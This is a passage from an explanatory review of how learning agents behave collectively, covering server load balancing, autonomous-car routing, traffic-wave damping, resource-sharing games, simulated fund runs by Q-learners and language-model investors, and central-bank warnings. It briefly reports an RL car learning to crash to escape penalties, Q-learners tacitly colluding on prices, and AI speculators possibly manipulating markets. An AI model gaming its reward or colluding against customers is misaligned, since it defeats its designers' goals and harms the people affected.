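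The effect of old information therefore depends on its age relative to how fast the system changes. *INFRAMIND* (2026) describes a system that assigns the work of language-model agents to different models according to how busy they are. In a test at 100 requests a minute, using load readings up to 10 seconds old did no harm. Accuracy was 57.8 per cent with fresh readings and 58.8 per cent with readings 10 seconds old, and the share of requests that met their deadline was 55.0 and 56.6 per cent respectively. But requests took about six minutes on average, so a 10-second delay was only about 3 per cent of that time. The test also covered only one level of load, and it is weak evidence about systems that handle a request in milliseconds. For those systems, *Load is not what you should balance* (2023) describes a load balancer called Prequal that is designed to use readings no more than a few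 milliseconds old, partly to avoid a rush of requests to whichever server looks fastest.

A router that ignores load also avoids herding because, like Itkin's fixed agents, it cannot react to out-of-date information. But it also cannot move requests away from an overloaded model. The *INFRAMIND* tests included an existing router of this kind, MasRouter. When the number of requests rose twentyfold, the share it sent to each model changed by little more than one percentage point.

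### Policies that avoid the herd

Mitzenmacher's remedy was to pick two servers at random and send the job to the one with the shorter queue. Few jobs share the same pair, so they spread out. In his simulations with 100 servers, jobs sent to a random server spent an average of 10 time units in the system, where one unit is the average time to process a job. Under the two-server rule, the average was 3.2 units when the information was 1 unit old, 4.9 when it was 5 units old and 6.7 when it was 10 units old. Once the information was old enough, random assignment gave shorter average times. Comparing three servers was worse than comparing two over a wide range of delays, because it sent more jobs to the same servers.

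Varying the age of the information also helped. When each job was assigned using queue lengths of a different, random age, even the shortest-queue policy did far better than when the information was equally old for every job. Jobs that arrived together were no longer all sent to the same server, and some were assigned using nearly fresh information. TranSend's engineers fixed their oscillations by adding each new job to the shared list as soon as it was assigned, without waiting for the server to report it.

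These ideas are still in use. *Astrolabe* (2025), a scheduler for servers that run language models, compares two randomly chosen servers for each request, because requests that arrive close together would otherwise all go to the same "best" server. *Distributed Dispatching in the Parallel Server Model* (2020) considers dispatchers that cannot communicate, and proposes designing their random choices jointly so that they do not all overload the same server. *Limiting the Oscillations in Queues with Delayed Information* (2019) shows that telling customers how fast each queue is growing, as well as how long it was, can raise the delay at which oscillation starts. Giving this extra information too much weight is counterproductive, and the paper proves that there is a best weight.

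Reinforcement learning can find policies of this kind by itself. Tahir, Cui and Koeppl (2022), in *Learning Mean-Field Control for Delayed Information Load Balancing in Large Queuing Systems*, trained a policy for systems with up to 1,000 servers and a million dispatchers. Each dispatcher sees the queue lengths of two random servers, updated only at fixed intervals. Each server can hold five jobs and drops any that arrive when it is full. The learned policy uses the distribution of queue lengths across the whole system to set how strongly dispatchers should favour the shorter of their two queues. Because the policy uses this distribution instead of modelling each dispatcher, training is no harder for a million dispatchers than for a thousand. Training took about 35 hours on 20 processor cores.

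Tahir and colleagues tested intervals from 1 to 10 average service times. The learned policy dropped fewer jobs than random choice at every interval. It did about as well as the two-server rule at an interval of 1 and dropped fewer jobs than that rule once the interval exceeded 2. A later paper, *Sparse Mean Field Load Balancing in Large Localized Queueing Systems* (Tahir, Cui and Koeppl, 2023), extends the approach to dispatchers that can reach only a few nearby servers. Each dispatcher either keeps its jobs for its own server or passes them to a random neighbour. In this version, the learned policy performed well against standard rules and other multi-agent learning methods.

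Learning agents can therefore act on old information without herding. But in both studies, all the dispatchers shared one policy, and training rewarded that policy for the whole system's performance. Rival firms' dispatchers would each try to finish their own jobs sooner.

Mitzenmacher simulated such selfishness by having most jobs follow the two-server rule while a minority went straight to the server with the shortest queue on the list. When the information was 1 time unit old and 1 per cent of jobs were selfish, those jobs took 2.2 units on average and the others took 3.2. With information 5 units old, the advantage disappeared once 5 per cent of jobs were selfish. With information 10 units old and a quarter of jobs selfish, the other jobs took 8.2 units and the selfish ones took 10.9, so they would have done better by choosing at random.

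Selfish agents that learn from their own average times would therefore have a reason to stop choosing the shortest queue before the herd grew large. Agents that care about deadlines would have less reason to stop. When the information was 10 units old and only 1 per cent of jobs were selfish, the selfish jobs took slightly longer on average than the others, but their times varied less, so an agent that mainly wants to avoid a very long wait might still prefer the shortest queue.

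## Do learning agents upset or calm road traffic and other shared resources?

Researchers have seen learning agents both upset and calm road traffic. Cars that learn their routes at the same time can fail to settle on stable choices, or settle on routes that leave human drivers worse off. However, cars that learn how to follow the vehicle ahead can shrink jams that human drivers create.

### Cars that learn their routes

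Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, simulated 22 commuters who choose between two routes every morning. Route 0 is shorter, but its drivers must give way where the routes meet. Route 1 is longer and has priority. The average trip takes 53 seconds if everyone takes route 0 and 66 seconds if everyone takes route 1. Both outcomes are equilibria. Even in the slower one, a driver who switched to route 0 alone would not gain, because they would have to give way to the rest.

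The simulated human drivers first settled on one of the two routes. Some of them then became self-driving cars that learned from scratch, each aiming only to shorten its own trip. A single self-driving car quickly learned to follow the crowd, whatever the algorithm. When ten cars learned at once, only two of seven algorithms settled, both versions of PPO. They needed about 1,000 days to relearn the slower equilibrium and much longer to relearn the faster one. With the other five, the cars still chose almost at random after 8,000 days. Some algorithms began to fail with only three to five learning cars.

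This differs from the overshoot in the earlier two-road model, where a road gets worse as it fills. Here each car on route 1 slows route 0, so the reward for taking route 1 rises as more cars take it, as in a run. While ten cars explore, some are always on route 1, which probably hides route 0's advantage from the others. When the human drivers could also change routes, the two successful algorithms still settled, but traffic drifted from the faster equilibrium towards the slower one.

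The network is deliberately difficult, and results from real street maps are much milder. Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, simulated 1,200 drivers in the Hungarian town of Csömör. After 1,000 days, 377 of them switched to autonomous cars that used deep Q-learning. These cars learned for 3,000 days while the human drivers kept their habits, and then everyone adapted for 2,000 days. In most of the experiments, the cars' prediction errors shrank further and steadied in this last phase, so mutual adaptation did not disrupt their learning.

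*Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (Psarou, Rams and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest of these experiments, with 1,035 vehicles in the German city of Ingolstadt. The self-driving cars trained for 10,000 days and were then tested for 100 days with fixed policies. The table shows how travel times changed when the self-driving cars optimized only their own trips. Its first row covers the runs of the five failed algorithms that started from the faster equilibrium.

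| Network | Learning cars | Did learning settle? | Human drivers' trips | All trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two routes | 10 of 22 | No | About 25–35% longer | About 26–35% longer |
| Csömör | 377 of 1,200 | Mostly | 0.7% longer | 1.0% shorter |
| Ingolstadt | 40% of 1,035 | Policies frozen for the test | 1.7% longer | 0.5% shorter |

In the two real networks, the self-driving cars mainly redistributed travel time. Their trips became 4.6 per cent shorter in Csömör and 3.7 per cent shorter in Ingolstadt. In Csömör they filled the best routes, and some human drivers moved to worse ones. Those drivers could reasonably call this unfair, but it isn't collective instability. The Ingolstadt figure assumes that human drivers never react, because their learning was switched off.

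*URB*, a benchmark that covers 29 real road networks, found that current multi-agent methods struggle to scale (*URB*, 2025). The thousands of days of training are another problem, because they are harmless only in a simulator. Psarou and her co-authors on the two-route study argue that no simulator yet reproduces human route choice well enough, so some of the learning would have to happen on real streets.

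### Charging a car for the delay it causes

As a remedy, Akman and colleagues tried "altruistic" cars, which were rewarded for reducing the average travel time of all drivers who set out within five minutes of them. Total travel time rose by 7 per cent. A likely reason is that one car's choice barely changes that average, while the other cars' exploration changes it constantly, so a car can hardly distinguish a good choice from a bad one.

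A better reward isolates the difference that one car makes:

reward = −(own travel time) − β × (delay caused to others)

The simulator finds the delay by rerunning the day without that car and adding up how much sooner everyone else arrives. Economists call this delay the car's marginal cost, and β sets how much it counts.

Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima*, tested such a reward on the two-route network with ten learning cars. The cars came close to the best outcome within roughly 100 to 400 days, depending on the algorithm. With deep Q-learning, the average human trip took 51 seconds, compared with 70 seconds when the cars were selfish.

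The setting favours this method because the outcome that is best for everyone is also an equilibrium for selfish drivers, so the extra term only has to make it easier to find. The term was also very strong. Each other driver's delay counted for at most 1, however long it was, but β was 200, so a car was penalised more for holding up one other driver by a few seconds than for the time its whole trip took. In the real network of Saint-Arnoult, with 10 learning cars among 111 travellers and a much smaller β, total travel time fell from 27,494 to 27,489 seconds, which could easily be chance.

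The Ingolstadt experiment shows more clearly what the method can do where selfish and shared interests differ. With β at 0.1, human trips were 1.1 per cent longer than before the self-driving cars arrived, compared with 1.7 per cent under selfish routing. The self-driving cars' own gain hardly changed, from 3.74 to 3.79 per cent, with a spread of about 0.7 points between runs. Doubling β to 0.2 helped human drivers slightly more but reduced the self-driving cars' gain by 1.3 points, and total travel time was slightly longer than under selfish routing. The useful range of β is therefore narrow, and finding it took millions of extra simulated days.

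Owners may also be tempted to switch the term off. When only the tenth of self-driving cars with the greatest influence on traffic used it, their trips became 0.2 per cent longer, while the selfish cars' trips became 4.2 per cent shorter. The influential cars may have had less to gain in the first place, since when a random tenth used the term, the cars in that tenth gained almost as much as the selfish ones.

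### How a tap on the brakes becomes a jam

On a busy highway, traffic can stop and restart with no accident or bottleneck ahead. This happens when a small disturbance grows as it passes back from car to car (*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, 2026). If a driver slows down slightly, the driver behind reacts a moment later and by then is too close. To restore the gap, that driver must go slower than the car in front for a while, so the next driver faces a bigger slowdown.

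This is the same gain, measured from one car to the next instead of from one round to the next. If each driver's drop in speed is 5 per cent larger than that of the car ahead, a drop of 2 mph becomes 6 mph after 24 cars and 23 mph after 50, and further back traffic stops completely.

To simulate such waves, Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, used a standard formula for human driving, the Intelligent Driver Model:

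acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ the driver's desired speed, and s the gap to the car ahead. The constant a scales the acceleration, and δ sets how sharply it fades near the desired speed. The desired gap s* grows with speed and with how fast the car is closing in. The driver speeds up on an open road and brakes when the gap is too short. With some settings, a line of drivers who all follow this sensible rule still amplifies each disturbance.

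One car that reacts more gently can absorb a stop-and-go wave. Jang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on a circular track, where 21 human drivers always produced such waves. When one vehicle switched to a handwritten smoothing rule, the variance in speed fell by 50 to 80 per cent and fuel use by 20 to 40 per cent.

On a highway with one controlled car in 25, the 24 human drivers between controlled cars together multiply a disturbance by 3.2 if each amplifies it by the 5 per cent given above. Each controlled car must therefore pass on less than 31 per cent of the disturbance to stop the wave from growing. With one controlled car in ten, passing on 64 per cent would be low enough.

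### Teaching cars to absorb waves

Jang and colleagues trained their controller in a one-lane simulator. The first car replayed a trip recorded on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. The learning car and 24 simulated human drivers followed it.

The first version penalised the learning car for fuel use and acceleration, and the car learned to crash because crashing ended the penalties. The second version rewarded the car for every moment it kept driving and penalised it for getting too close or falling too far behind. The car still crashed, and most of the resulting controllers made fuel economy worse. Even when the learning car saved fuel, total fuel use in the traffic did not fall.

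The third version minimised the fuel used by all 25 vehicles. The crashes stopped, and fuel economy across the whole line rose by 20 per cent. Later versions added a penalty for long gaps and a target speed from a central server. The final version adjusted the speed and gap settings of the car's ordinary cruise control, so it could run on many more vehicles.

In further simulations with 4 per cent of cars controlled, the benefit depended on the traffic. In a stop-and-go wave, fuel economy rose from 37.9 miles per gallon to between 46 and 49, while slightly more cars got through and average speed fell slightly. At a bottleneck, fuel economy rose only from 33.6 to 34.6, although 15 per cent more cars got through. In free-flowing traffic, it did not change. The policy that worked best in waves would have slowed free-flowing traffic by more than a quarter, so the team used a separate policy above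 60 mph.

### One hundred cars on Interstate 24

The field test ran during the morning rush hour from 14 to 18 November 2022. The test used 100 specially equipped Nissan Rogues, according to Vanderbilt University's *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed*. The cars controlled their own speed but not their steering. The central server sent them target speeds based on traffic data about three minutes old. Almost 300 cameras on roadside poles recorded the traffic, according to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023).

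The test established that a policy learned in simulation could run on a large fleet in ordinary traffic. The fuel savings above were simulated, not measured on the highway. The closest evidence to a road measurement for the learned controllers comes from an earlier trial with four cars. Jang and colleagues took the recorded paths of these cars and the vehicles just ahead of them and replayed them in the simulator. They found increased energy efficiency and little difference between simulated and real driving.

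The effect of RL is hard to isolate in the larger test for two reasons. First, the team tried several controllers over the five mornings, some learned and some based on mathematical models, so a smoother rush hour would not by itself show that the learned controllers worked. Second, the fleet of 100 cars was small for a road that carries more than 150,000 vehicles a day. To match the 4 per cent share used in simulation, the cars would have to drive among only 2,400 others.

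### Why did these cars calm traffic?

The controller failed when it was rewarded for its own fuel economy and worked when it was rewarded for the whole line's, so rewarding the shared goal is part of the explanation. But the third version also looked further ahead and used the leading car's past speeds, which may explain some of the improvement.

The altruistic cars in Csömör also had a shared goal, and they made traffic worse. The highway goal differed in covering only the 24 vehicles directly behind the learning car, whose fuel use depends heavily on how that car drives. That car was also the only agent learning in the simulator. The leader replayed a recording and the human drivers followed a fixed formula, so its environment was stationary. The team then froze the learned policy and copied it to the fleet.

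The controlled cars help calm traffic because their fixed response to the car ahead is gentle. Freezing a policy is not enough by itself. The simulated human drivers also follow a fixed rule, and Jang and colleagues note that even ordinary cruise control can produce stop-and-go waves.

Cars can also learn to calm traffic while other cars are learning. In an earlier simulation of a California freeway, which Jang and colleagues also describe, many cars learned at once, and each was rewarded for saving fuel. With 10 per cent of vehicles controlled, average fuel use across the highway fell by 25 per cent with no loss of throughput. Smooth driving saves fuel for a car and for those behind it, so the learners' interests hardly conflict.

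The agents driving the fleet were also identical, which helped in this task. If one car halves a disturbance, a second car further back halves what reaches it, and no car needs to behave differently from the rest. Sharing a scarce resource is harder because identical agents have to do different things.

### The bar that is too popular

The El Farol bar problem is named after a real bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico (*Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, 2025). People enjoy the bar unless it is crowded, and each person must decide independently whether to go. In the version used in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026), an agent that goes receives a reward of 10 if fewer than 70 per cent of agents attend and −2 otherwise, while an agent that stays at home receives 1.

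With 100 agents, the average payoff is highest, at 7.2, when 69 go. If all of them follow the same rule and predict the same attendance, they either all go and get −2 each, or all stay at home and get 1 each. If each agent instead decides randomly, going with a probability of 60 per cent, the bar is rarely crowded and the average payoff is about 6.2, the highest that identical agents can reach by choosing independently.

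But self-interested learners won't stay at 60 per cent, because the average reward there is about 9.6 for going and 1 for staying at home. Every agent learns to go more often, until crowding removes the advantage when each goes with a probability of about 72 per cent. The average reward for going is then also 1, so the agents do no better than if the bar did not exist.

The agents can do much better if they come to behave differently from one another. If 69 agents always go and 31 never do, the result is an efficient but unfair equilibrium. Nobody gains by changing, since an agent who switched from staying home to going would be the seventieth and earn −2.

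The minority game is a simpler related problem in which an odd number of players repeatedly choose between two sides, and those on the less crowded side win. With 101 players, at most 50 can win. If they all choose by coin toss, about 46 or 47 win on average, and if they all choose the same side, nobody wins.

In *Optimal coordination of resources* (2023), Q-learners played this game. They all started with estimates of zero, took random first actions, and updated their estimates simultaneously after each round. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) reports that the players get stuck in a partly coordinated state if they explore too little. With a moderate amount of exploration, they divide optimally, provided they give weight to both past experience and future rewards.

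Players that explore too much do worse than coin-tossers. Completely random players would match coin-tossers, so these players must still be reacting to past results enough to move together. Exploration therefore helps here only within a range, whereas in the network games more of it always made learning settle.

These players had no shared goal in their rewards and no central controller, so neither is essential for calm. But they did have separate histories, which by chance led them to different estimates, much as one lucky exploration separated the two depot robots.

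Agents that all read the same information may lack such differences. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), AI agents chose among services after receiving the same correct evidence that capacity had increased. They responded with the same probabilities and left part of the capacity unused. Groups completed more jobs when each agent's prompt contained a different number than when all the prompts contained the same number, even though the overall rate of each choice was nearly the same. The gain came from which agents made which choices, which suggests that a designer can reduce crowding without changing anyone's incentives.

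### Do more capable agents share better?

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), AI agents repeatedly decided whether to request a shared resource without knowing its capacity or how many others wanted it. Mixing different models and adding reinforcement learning both increased overload when the resource was scarce, but reduced it to almost nothing when the resource was plentiful. The agents also formed "tribes", which made overload somewhat less likely under scarcity and slightly more likely under abundance.

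Averaging may explain why diversity can hurt. Suppose 100 agents each request the resource half the time. If they always act together, demand is either 0 or 100, so any capacity in between is exceeded in half of all rounds. If they act independently, demand stays close to 50, so a capacity of 60 is exceeded in about 2 per cent of rounds, but a capacity of 40 is exceeded in 97 per cent. Tribes would partly restore the joint movement, which fits with their effects being the opposite of diversity's. Reinforcement learning may act like diversity by giving agents different histories.

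Whether diversity is harmful under scarcity also depends on how the harm from an overload grows with its size. With a capacity of 40, the synchronised agents exceed it by 60 half the time, or by 30 on average. The independent agents exceed it more often, but by only about 10 on average. Independence would therefore be worse for a battery that shuts down at any overload, but better for a server that slows down in proportion to the excess.

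When a resource is truly scarce, agents also need a reason to ask for less. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes five AI services, for text, images, video, code and voice, that share one server. Each benefits from requesting more computing power, and together they can overload the server even when a workable division exists. Diversity cannot solve this, because total demand is too high however the agents spread their requests. Charging each agent for the delay it causes, as in the route-choice experiments, would address the incentive directly.

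## Do learning investors make runs and crashes more likely?

A run on a fund or a bank tends to grow because each withdrawal gives others more reason to withdraw, unlike crowding on a server. Simulated investors that learn by trial and error run when they have no need to. They seem to do so mainly because they all misjudge risk in the same way, and much less because they respond to one another.

### A fund that investors can leave

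*Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank (ECB) working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, tests simulated investors on a standard problem from the theory of financial crises. Fifty investors each hold one share in a mutual fund. Thirty can redeem, which means cashing in their share today for a payment of 1, while the other twenty always stay. If nobody redeems, each share later pays 2θ, where θ measures the strength of the economy from 0 to 1.

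Redeeming hurts those who stay, because the fund must sell assets in a hurry and at a discount. To pay out 1, it has to sell assets worth 1.25. If W investors redeem, each remaining share therefore pays

2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

Suppose θ is 0.6. Staying pays 1.20 if everyone stays, 1 if 20 others leave, and 0.79 if all 29 other active investors leave. Leaving pays 1. An investor should therefore stay if it expects fewer than 20 others to leave, and leave if it expects more. Either expectation comes true if everyone shares it, so theory allows two equilibria, one in which everyone stays and gets 1.20 and another in which all 30 leave and get 1.

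Investors' expectations about each other matter only when θ is between 0.5 and about 0.76. Below that range, staying pays less than 1 even if nobody leaves, so leaving is always better. Above it, staying pays more than 1 even if the other 29 investors leave, so staying is always better.

If investors can't see θ and each receive a slightly different private estimate of it, theory gives a single answer. They should leave if their estimate is below about 0.57 and stay if it is above. An investor whose estimate is exactly at this threshold can't tell whether most of the others have higher or lower estimates, and so has to treat every number of departures from 0 to 29 as equally likely. On that assumption, staying breaks even at that value of θ.

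### Thirty Q-learners and thirty language models

Anand and colleagues first filled the thirty active places with Q-learners, which observed θ in each of 500,000 rounds and had a learning rate of 0.1. The learners' exploration rate fell from 37 per cent after 100,000 rounds to under 1 per cent by the end. The economists repeated the training 25 times.

They then replaced the Q-learners with thirty separate copies of DeepSeek's R1, a language model that reasons in writing before it answers. Each copy received the rules and the payoff formula in a prompt and made one decision, so these investors did not learn from experience.

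Both groups also played a version with default risk, in which the fund's investments succeed with probability θ and pay at a rate of 2. If they fail, everyone who stayed gets nothing. The average payoff is the same as before, so investors that care only about the average payoff should not change their behaviour.

| What the investors face | Q-learners | Language-model investors |
|---|---|---|
| θ known, no default | All leave below 0.56, all stay above it | Split between 0.5 and 0.76, unanimous elsewhere |
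| θ known, default possible | Leave together up to roughly 0.85 | Almost the same as without default |
| Precise private estimates, no default | Close to theory | Close to theory |
| Noisier private estimates, no default | Too many leave, and the group stays split | Close to theory |

Without default risk, the Q-learners did well. They switched between staying and leaving at the same point every time they were trained, so the uncertainty that theory allows never arose. At that point, 0.558, leaving and staying pay the same if every other investor chooses between them at random with equal odds, which is roughly how the others behave early in training. No run happened in more than three quarters of the middle range, although one was possible there.

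The result was very different with default risk. At θ = 0.8, staying is the better choice whatever the others do, and it pays 1.6 on average if nobody leaves, but the Q-learners still left for a certain payoff of 1.

### The hot stove effect

The cause is a bias that builds up when a learner stops trying an option after bad luck. At θ = 0.8, for example, staying pays 2 in four rounds out of five and nothing in the fifth, as long as the others stay too. A Q-learner that stops choosing to stay after an unlucky round can keep underestimating the payoff from staying.

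1. The investor has learned the correct values, 1.6 for staying and 1 for leaving, so it stays.
2. The fund defaults, and the estimate for staying drops by a tenth to 1.44. If four more defaults follow in a row, it falls to 1.30, 1.17, 1.05 and 0.94.
3. Leaving now looks better, so the investor leaves and collects 1 in every round.
4. Since it no longer stays, it no longer sees staying pay 2. Only exploration could correct the estimate, and by late in the training it rarely explores.

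The chance of five defaults in a row is only 1 in 3,125, but such a streak is very likely to occur in 500,000 rounds. A run of successes pushes the estimate above 1.6, but the investor then keeps staying and later rounds bring the estimate back down, so only the pessimistic errors last. Jerker Denrell and James March named this the hot stove effect in 2001, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one.

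Anand and colleagues tested the explanation by making defaults less severe. When a failed investment returned 0.75 per share and the average payoff stayed the same, the Q-learners no longer withdrew in the range where staying is always right. The estimate would then fall from 1.6 to below 1 only after twelve defaults in a row.

Slower learning also helped. At θ = 0.8, Q-learners first learned to stay, whatever their learning rate. The faster learners all left later, while the slowest were still in the fund when training ended. Anand and colleagues think slow learning delays a run but doesn't prevent it. They are right in principle, but the delay can be very long. At a learning rate of 0.01, the estimate would fall below 1 only after 47 straight defaults or a similarly lopsided stretch, which might not happen in the lifetime of any real fund.

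In another test, all the investors could redeem and the fund could run out of cash, leaving those at the back of the queue with nothing. Redeeming was now risky too, yet needless redemptions increased, and the Q-learners now redeemed together up to a θ of about 0.95. An investor who redeems is paid at least some of the time, whereas one who stays in an emptied fund always loses everything.

The experiment probably overstates the danger for an ordinary mutual fund, because a diversified fund seldom loses everything at once and investors who have left can still look up its returns. A learner that updated both estimates every round, as the drivers on the two roads did, would soon recover from an unlucky streak. The result is more worrying for assets that can become worthless overnight and for learners that see only the results of their own trades.

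### Is it herding?

The Q-learners cannot be copying one another, because they never see what the others choose. Their behavior could instead be a run, since each departure lowers the payoff from staying, or it could have a shared cause. When the fund defaults, every investor that stayed gets nothing in the same round, and because they all have the same learning rate, their estimates fall together.

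When the other investors leave, it does become harder for an investor to learn to stay again. Suppose an investor's estimated payoff from staying has dropped to 0.94. If the others are still in the fund, a single lucky trial of staying pays 2 and raises the estimate to 1.05, so the investor stays from then on. If the other 29 have left, the same trial pays only 1.31 and raises the estimate to 0.98, which is still too low for the investor to keep staying.

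If a run depends on mutual fear, it should shrink when selling assets early costs little, because one investor's departure then hardly affects the rest. Anand and colleagues varied this cost by making the fund sell assets worth between 1.05 and 1.35 to pay out 1. With default risk and precise private estimates, the Q-learners left at almost every level of θ, whatever the cost. Most of their run therefore looks like thirty investors each making the same mistake, not herding in the strict sense. The cleanest test would be a lone Q-learner facing default risk. The published experiment tested a lone Q-learner only without default risk, where the learner chose almost perfectly.

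The distinction affects what regulators should look for. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that regulators should limit how many firms depend on any single foundation model. In this game, that rule would have singled out the language-model investors, which disagreed even though they were thirty copies of one model. It would have missed the Q-learners, which left together although they shared only a learning method and a history of defaults. Anand and colleagues want supervisors to collect data on what kinds of AI firms use and how they train it.

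### Why did thirty copies of one model disagree?

For each θ in the middle range, the language-model investors' written reasoning worked out from the payoffs almost exactly how many departures would make staying no longer worthwhile, with or without default risk. Their reasoning differed only in its assumptions about the other investors.

Anand and colleagues used another language model to classify the investors' reasoning at θ = 0.55. Some investors assumed that everyone would choose the outcome that was best for all, and they stayed. Others left because they assumed that everyone would play safe, assumed that either choice was equally likely, or were guarding against the worst case. The prompts were identical and the randomness setting was zero, so tiny numerical differences in the computation were enough to make copies of the model reason differently.

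Fewer investors chose the equivalent of leaving when the prompt described the same game without mentioning funds or money. Anand and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback has made such models cautious about financial risk.

When only some investors leave, they do less damage than a full run, but someone always ends up worse off than necessary. At θ = 0.6, if ten investors leave, those who stay earn 1.13 and the ten have given up a profit. If 25 leave, those who stay earn 0.90. The fund's manager cannot tell in advance which will happen.

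The disagreement disappeared when investors received private estimates of θ. With the noisier estimates, at θ = 0.55, all thirty reasoned that any other investor would leave on seeing an estimate below some threshold. Sixteen left and fourteen stayed because their estimates differed. But the prompt explained exactly how the estimates were generated, and some investors named the textbook theory for this kind of game in their reasoning. Anand and colleagues expect more disagreement if investors do not receive that explanation.

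The same noise made Q-learners leave too often. Those with low estimates left, which reduced the payoff for those who stayed, so some of them later learned to leave too. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, a summary of the study, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) call Q-learners unresponsive to private signals, but the working paper shows this clear bias towards leaving. Noise did help when default was possible, because it kept some Q-learners in the fund. Almost all of them left when their estimates were precise.

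Each language-model investor decided only once, so the experiment cannot show what they would do after watching others leave. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports that in simulated asset markets, where they trade repeatedly, language models relied more on an asset's underlying value than people do and did not produce the large bubbles that human traders do. They also follow the crowd less than people do in a classic herding experiment. But their trading strategies varied less than people's, which again raises the risk of monoculture.

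### Investors that plan ahead

The Q-learners in the fund looked only at the payoff of the current round. Agents that look further ahead might cause a different problem. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) introduces research by the finance professors Winston Wei Dou and Itay Goldstein on how well-informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall.

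Suppose a share is worth 100, and speculators who know this buy enough to push the price to 103. Trend-followers notice the rise and buy too, which takes the price to 108. The speculators sell to them as the price rises, and it later drops back to 100. The speculators paid more than the share was worth, so their purchase makes sense only because they could resell at a higher price. An agent could learn this strategy if it planned several steps ahead, but not if it valued only its next payoff.

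In 1990, De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann showed that rational speculators can profit by buying ahead of trend-followers, and that this can destabilise prices. If several learning agents came to act together without any agreement, they could move a price further than one could alone, and a regulator would find no messages between them.

Some trend-followers are very predictable. A leveraged exchange-traded fund that promises twice the daily return of a share index might hold shares worth 200, half of them bought with borrowed money. If the shares fall by 10 per cent, they are worth 180, and after the debt of 100 the investors' stake is 80. To bring its holdings back to twice that stake, the fund must sell shares worth 20 into a falling market. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) cites recent swings in South Korean shares as evidence that such rebalancing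 can amplify a fall. The fund follows a fixed rule and does not learn, but an agent that could plan would know in advance roughly how much the fund had to sell.

### When learners are too stable

Learning agents can also settle into stable behavior that harms others. In a 2020 experiment by Emilio Calvano and co-authors, Q-learners set prices for competing firms and reliably learned to keep them above the competitive level, without communicating. If one firm cut its price, the others cut theirs too, and prices then gradually returned to the high level. The group was stable because the disturbance died out, but this stability left customers paying more than they would have under competition.

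Anand and colleagues recount that other researchers have since found similar behaviour in auctions and simulated asset markets, and with deep reinforcement learning and language models as well as Q-learning. They describe collusion among sellers as "win-win" coordination, because it benefits the sellers, and the behaviour of the fund's investors as "lose-lose", because it made them all poorer.

### What the 2010 flash crash shows

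On 6 May 2010, US share indices that had already lost about 4 per cent that day fell another 5 or 6 per cent within minutes, then rebounded almost as fast. US regulators put much of the blame on one firm's program for selling 75,000 stock-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price. High-frequency traders bought many of these contracts and quickly sold them on to one another, which raised the trading volume and so made the program sell faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, although the same firm had once taken more than five hours to sell as much.

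People still argue about the causes. In 2015 US authorities also accused a trader in London of adding to the pressure with orders he never meant to have filled. But the loop between volume and selling shows that programs with simple rules can amplify a large sale before people can react. Prices began to recover after a five-second pause in trading, so such amplification can also be temporary.

The crash is much weaker evidence about learning agents, because the selling program did not learn. A reinforcement learner rewarded for getting a good price would have had a reason to slow its selling as the price fell, but one trained only in calm markets would have had no experience of such a fall. The hot stove effect might also make the next crash worse, if automated traders that normally stand ready to buy learned from one heavy loss to withdraw at the first sign of trouble. We cannot tell from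 the events of 2010 which of these effects would be stronger.

### How the Bank of England's view has changed

Jonathan Hall sits on the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors threats to the UK financial system as a whole. His May 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), explored how firms' use of AI models could endanger financial stability. According to Global Trading's report on the speech, also titled *Monsters in the deep?*, he warned that "deep trading agents" might collude in ways that are hard to detect or might make markets more volatile. In April 2025, the Bank of England added in *Financial Stability in Focus* that more advanced AI strategies could lead firms to take increasingly similar positions and act alike under stress.

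These were warnings about the future. Hall told members of parliament on 15 October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time, as Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. He did name herding as a possible risk.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee judged in March 2026 that the risks were likely to grow, "potentially rapidly", and asked for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets (*Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026). A parliamentary committee had accused the Bank of waiting to see what would happen. Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, rejected this in a letter published in April. She wrote that the Bank's testing would focus on herding that could amplify sell-offs, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI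 Risks to Financial System* (2026).

In *Agents of change*, a speech to central bankers on 30 June, Breeden (2026) argued that agents which respond in similar ways to the same triggers could amplify volatility in a crisis, especially if their objectives drifted from what their owners or the public wanted. She said that trading firms were mostly using autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. She wanted the Bank to explore whether public policy goals could be built into agents' objectives, and whether markets need a way to stop trading if faulty models cause a collapse.

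In November Hall returned to the subject and warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity, the ready supply of buyers and sellers that a market needs (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). On 19 November the Financial Policy Committee concluded that agents could collectively destabilise markets even if each one did what its owner intended.

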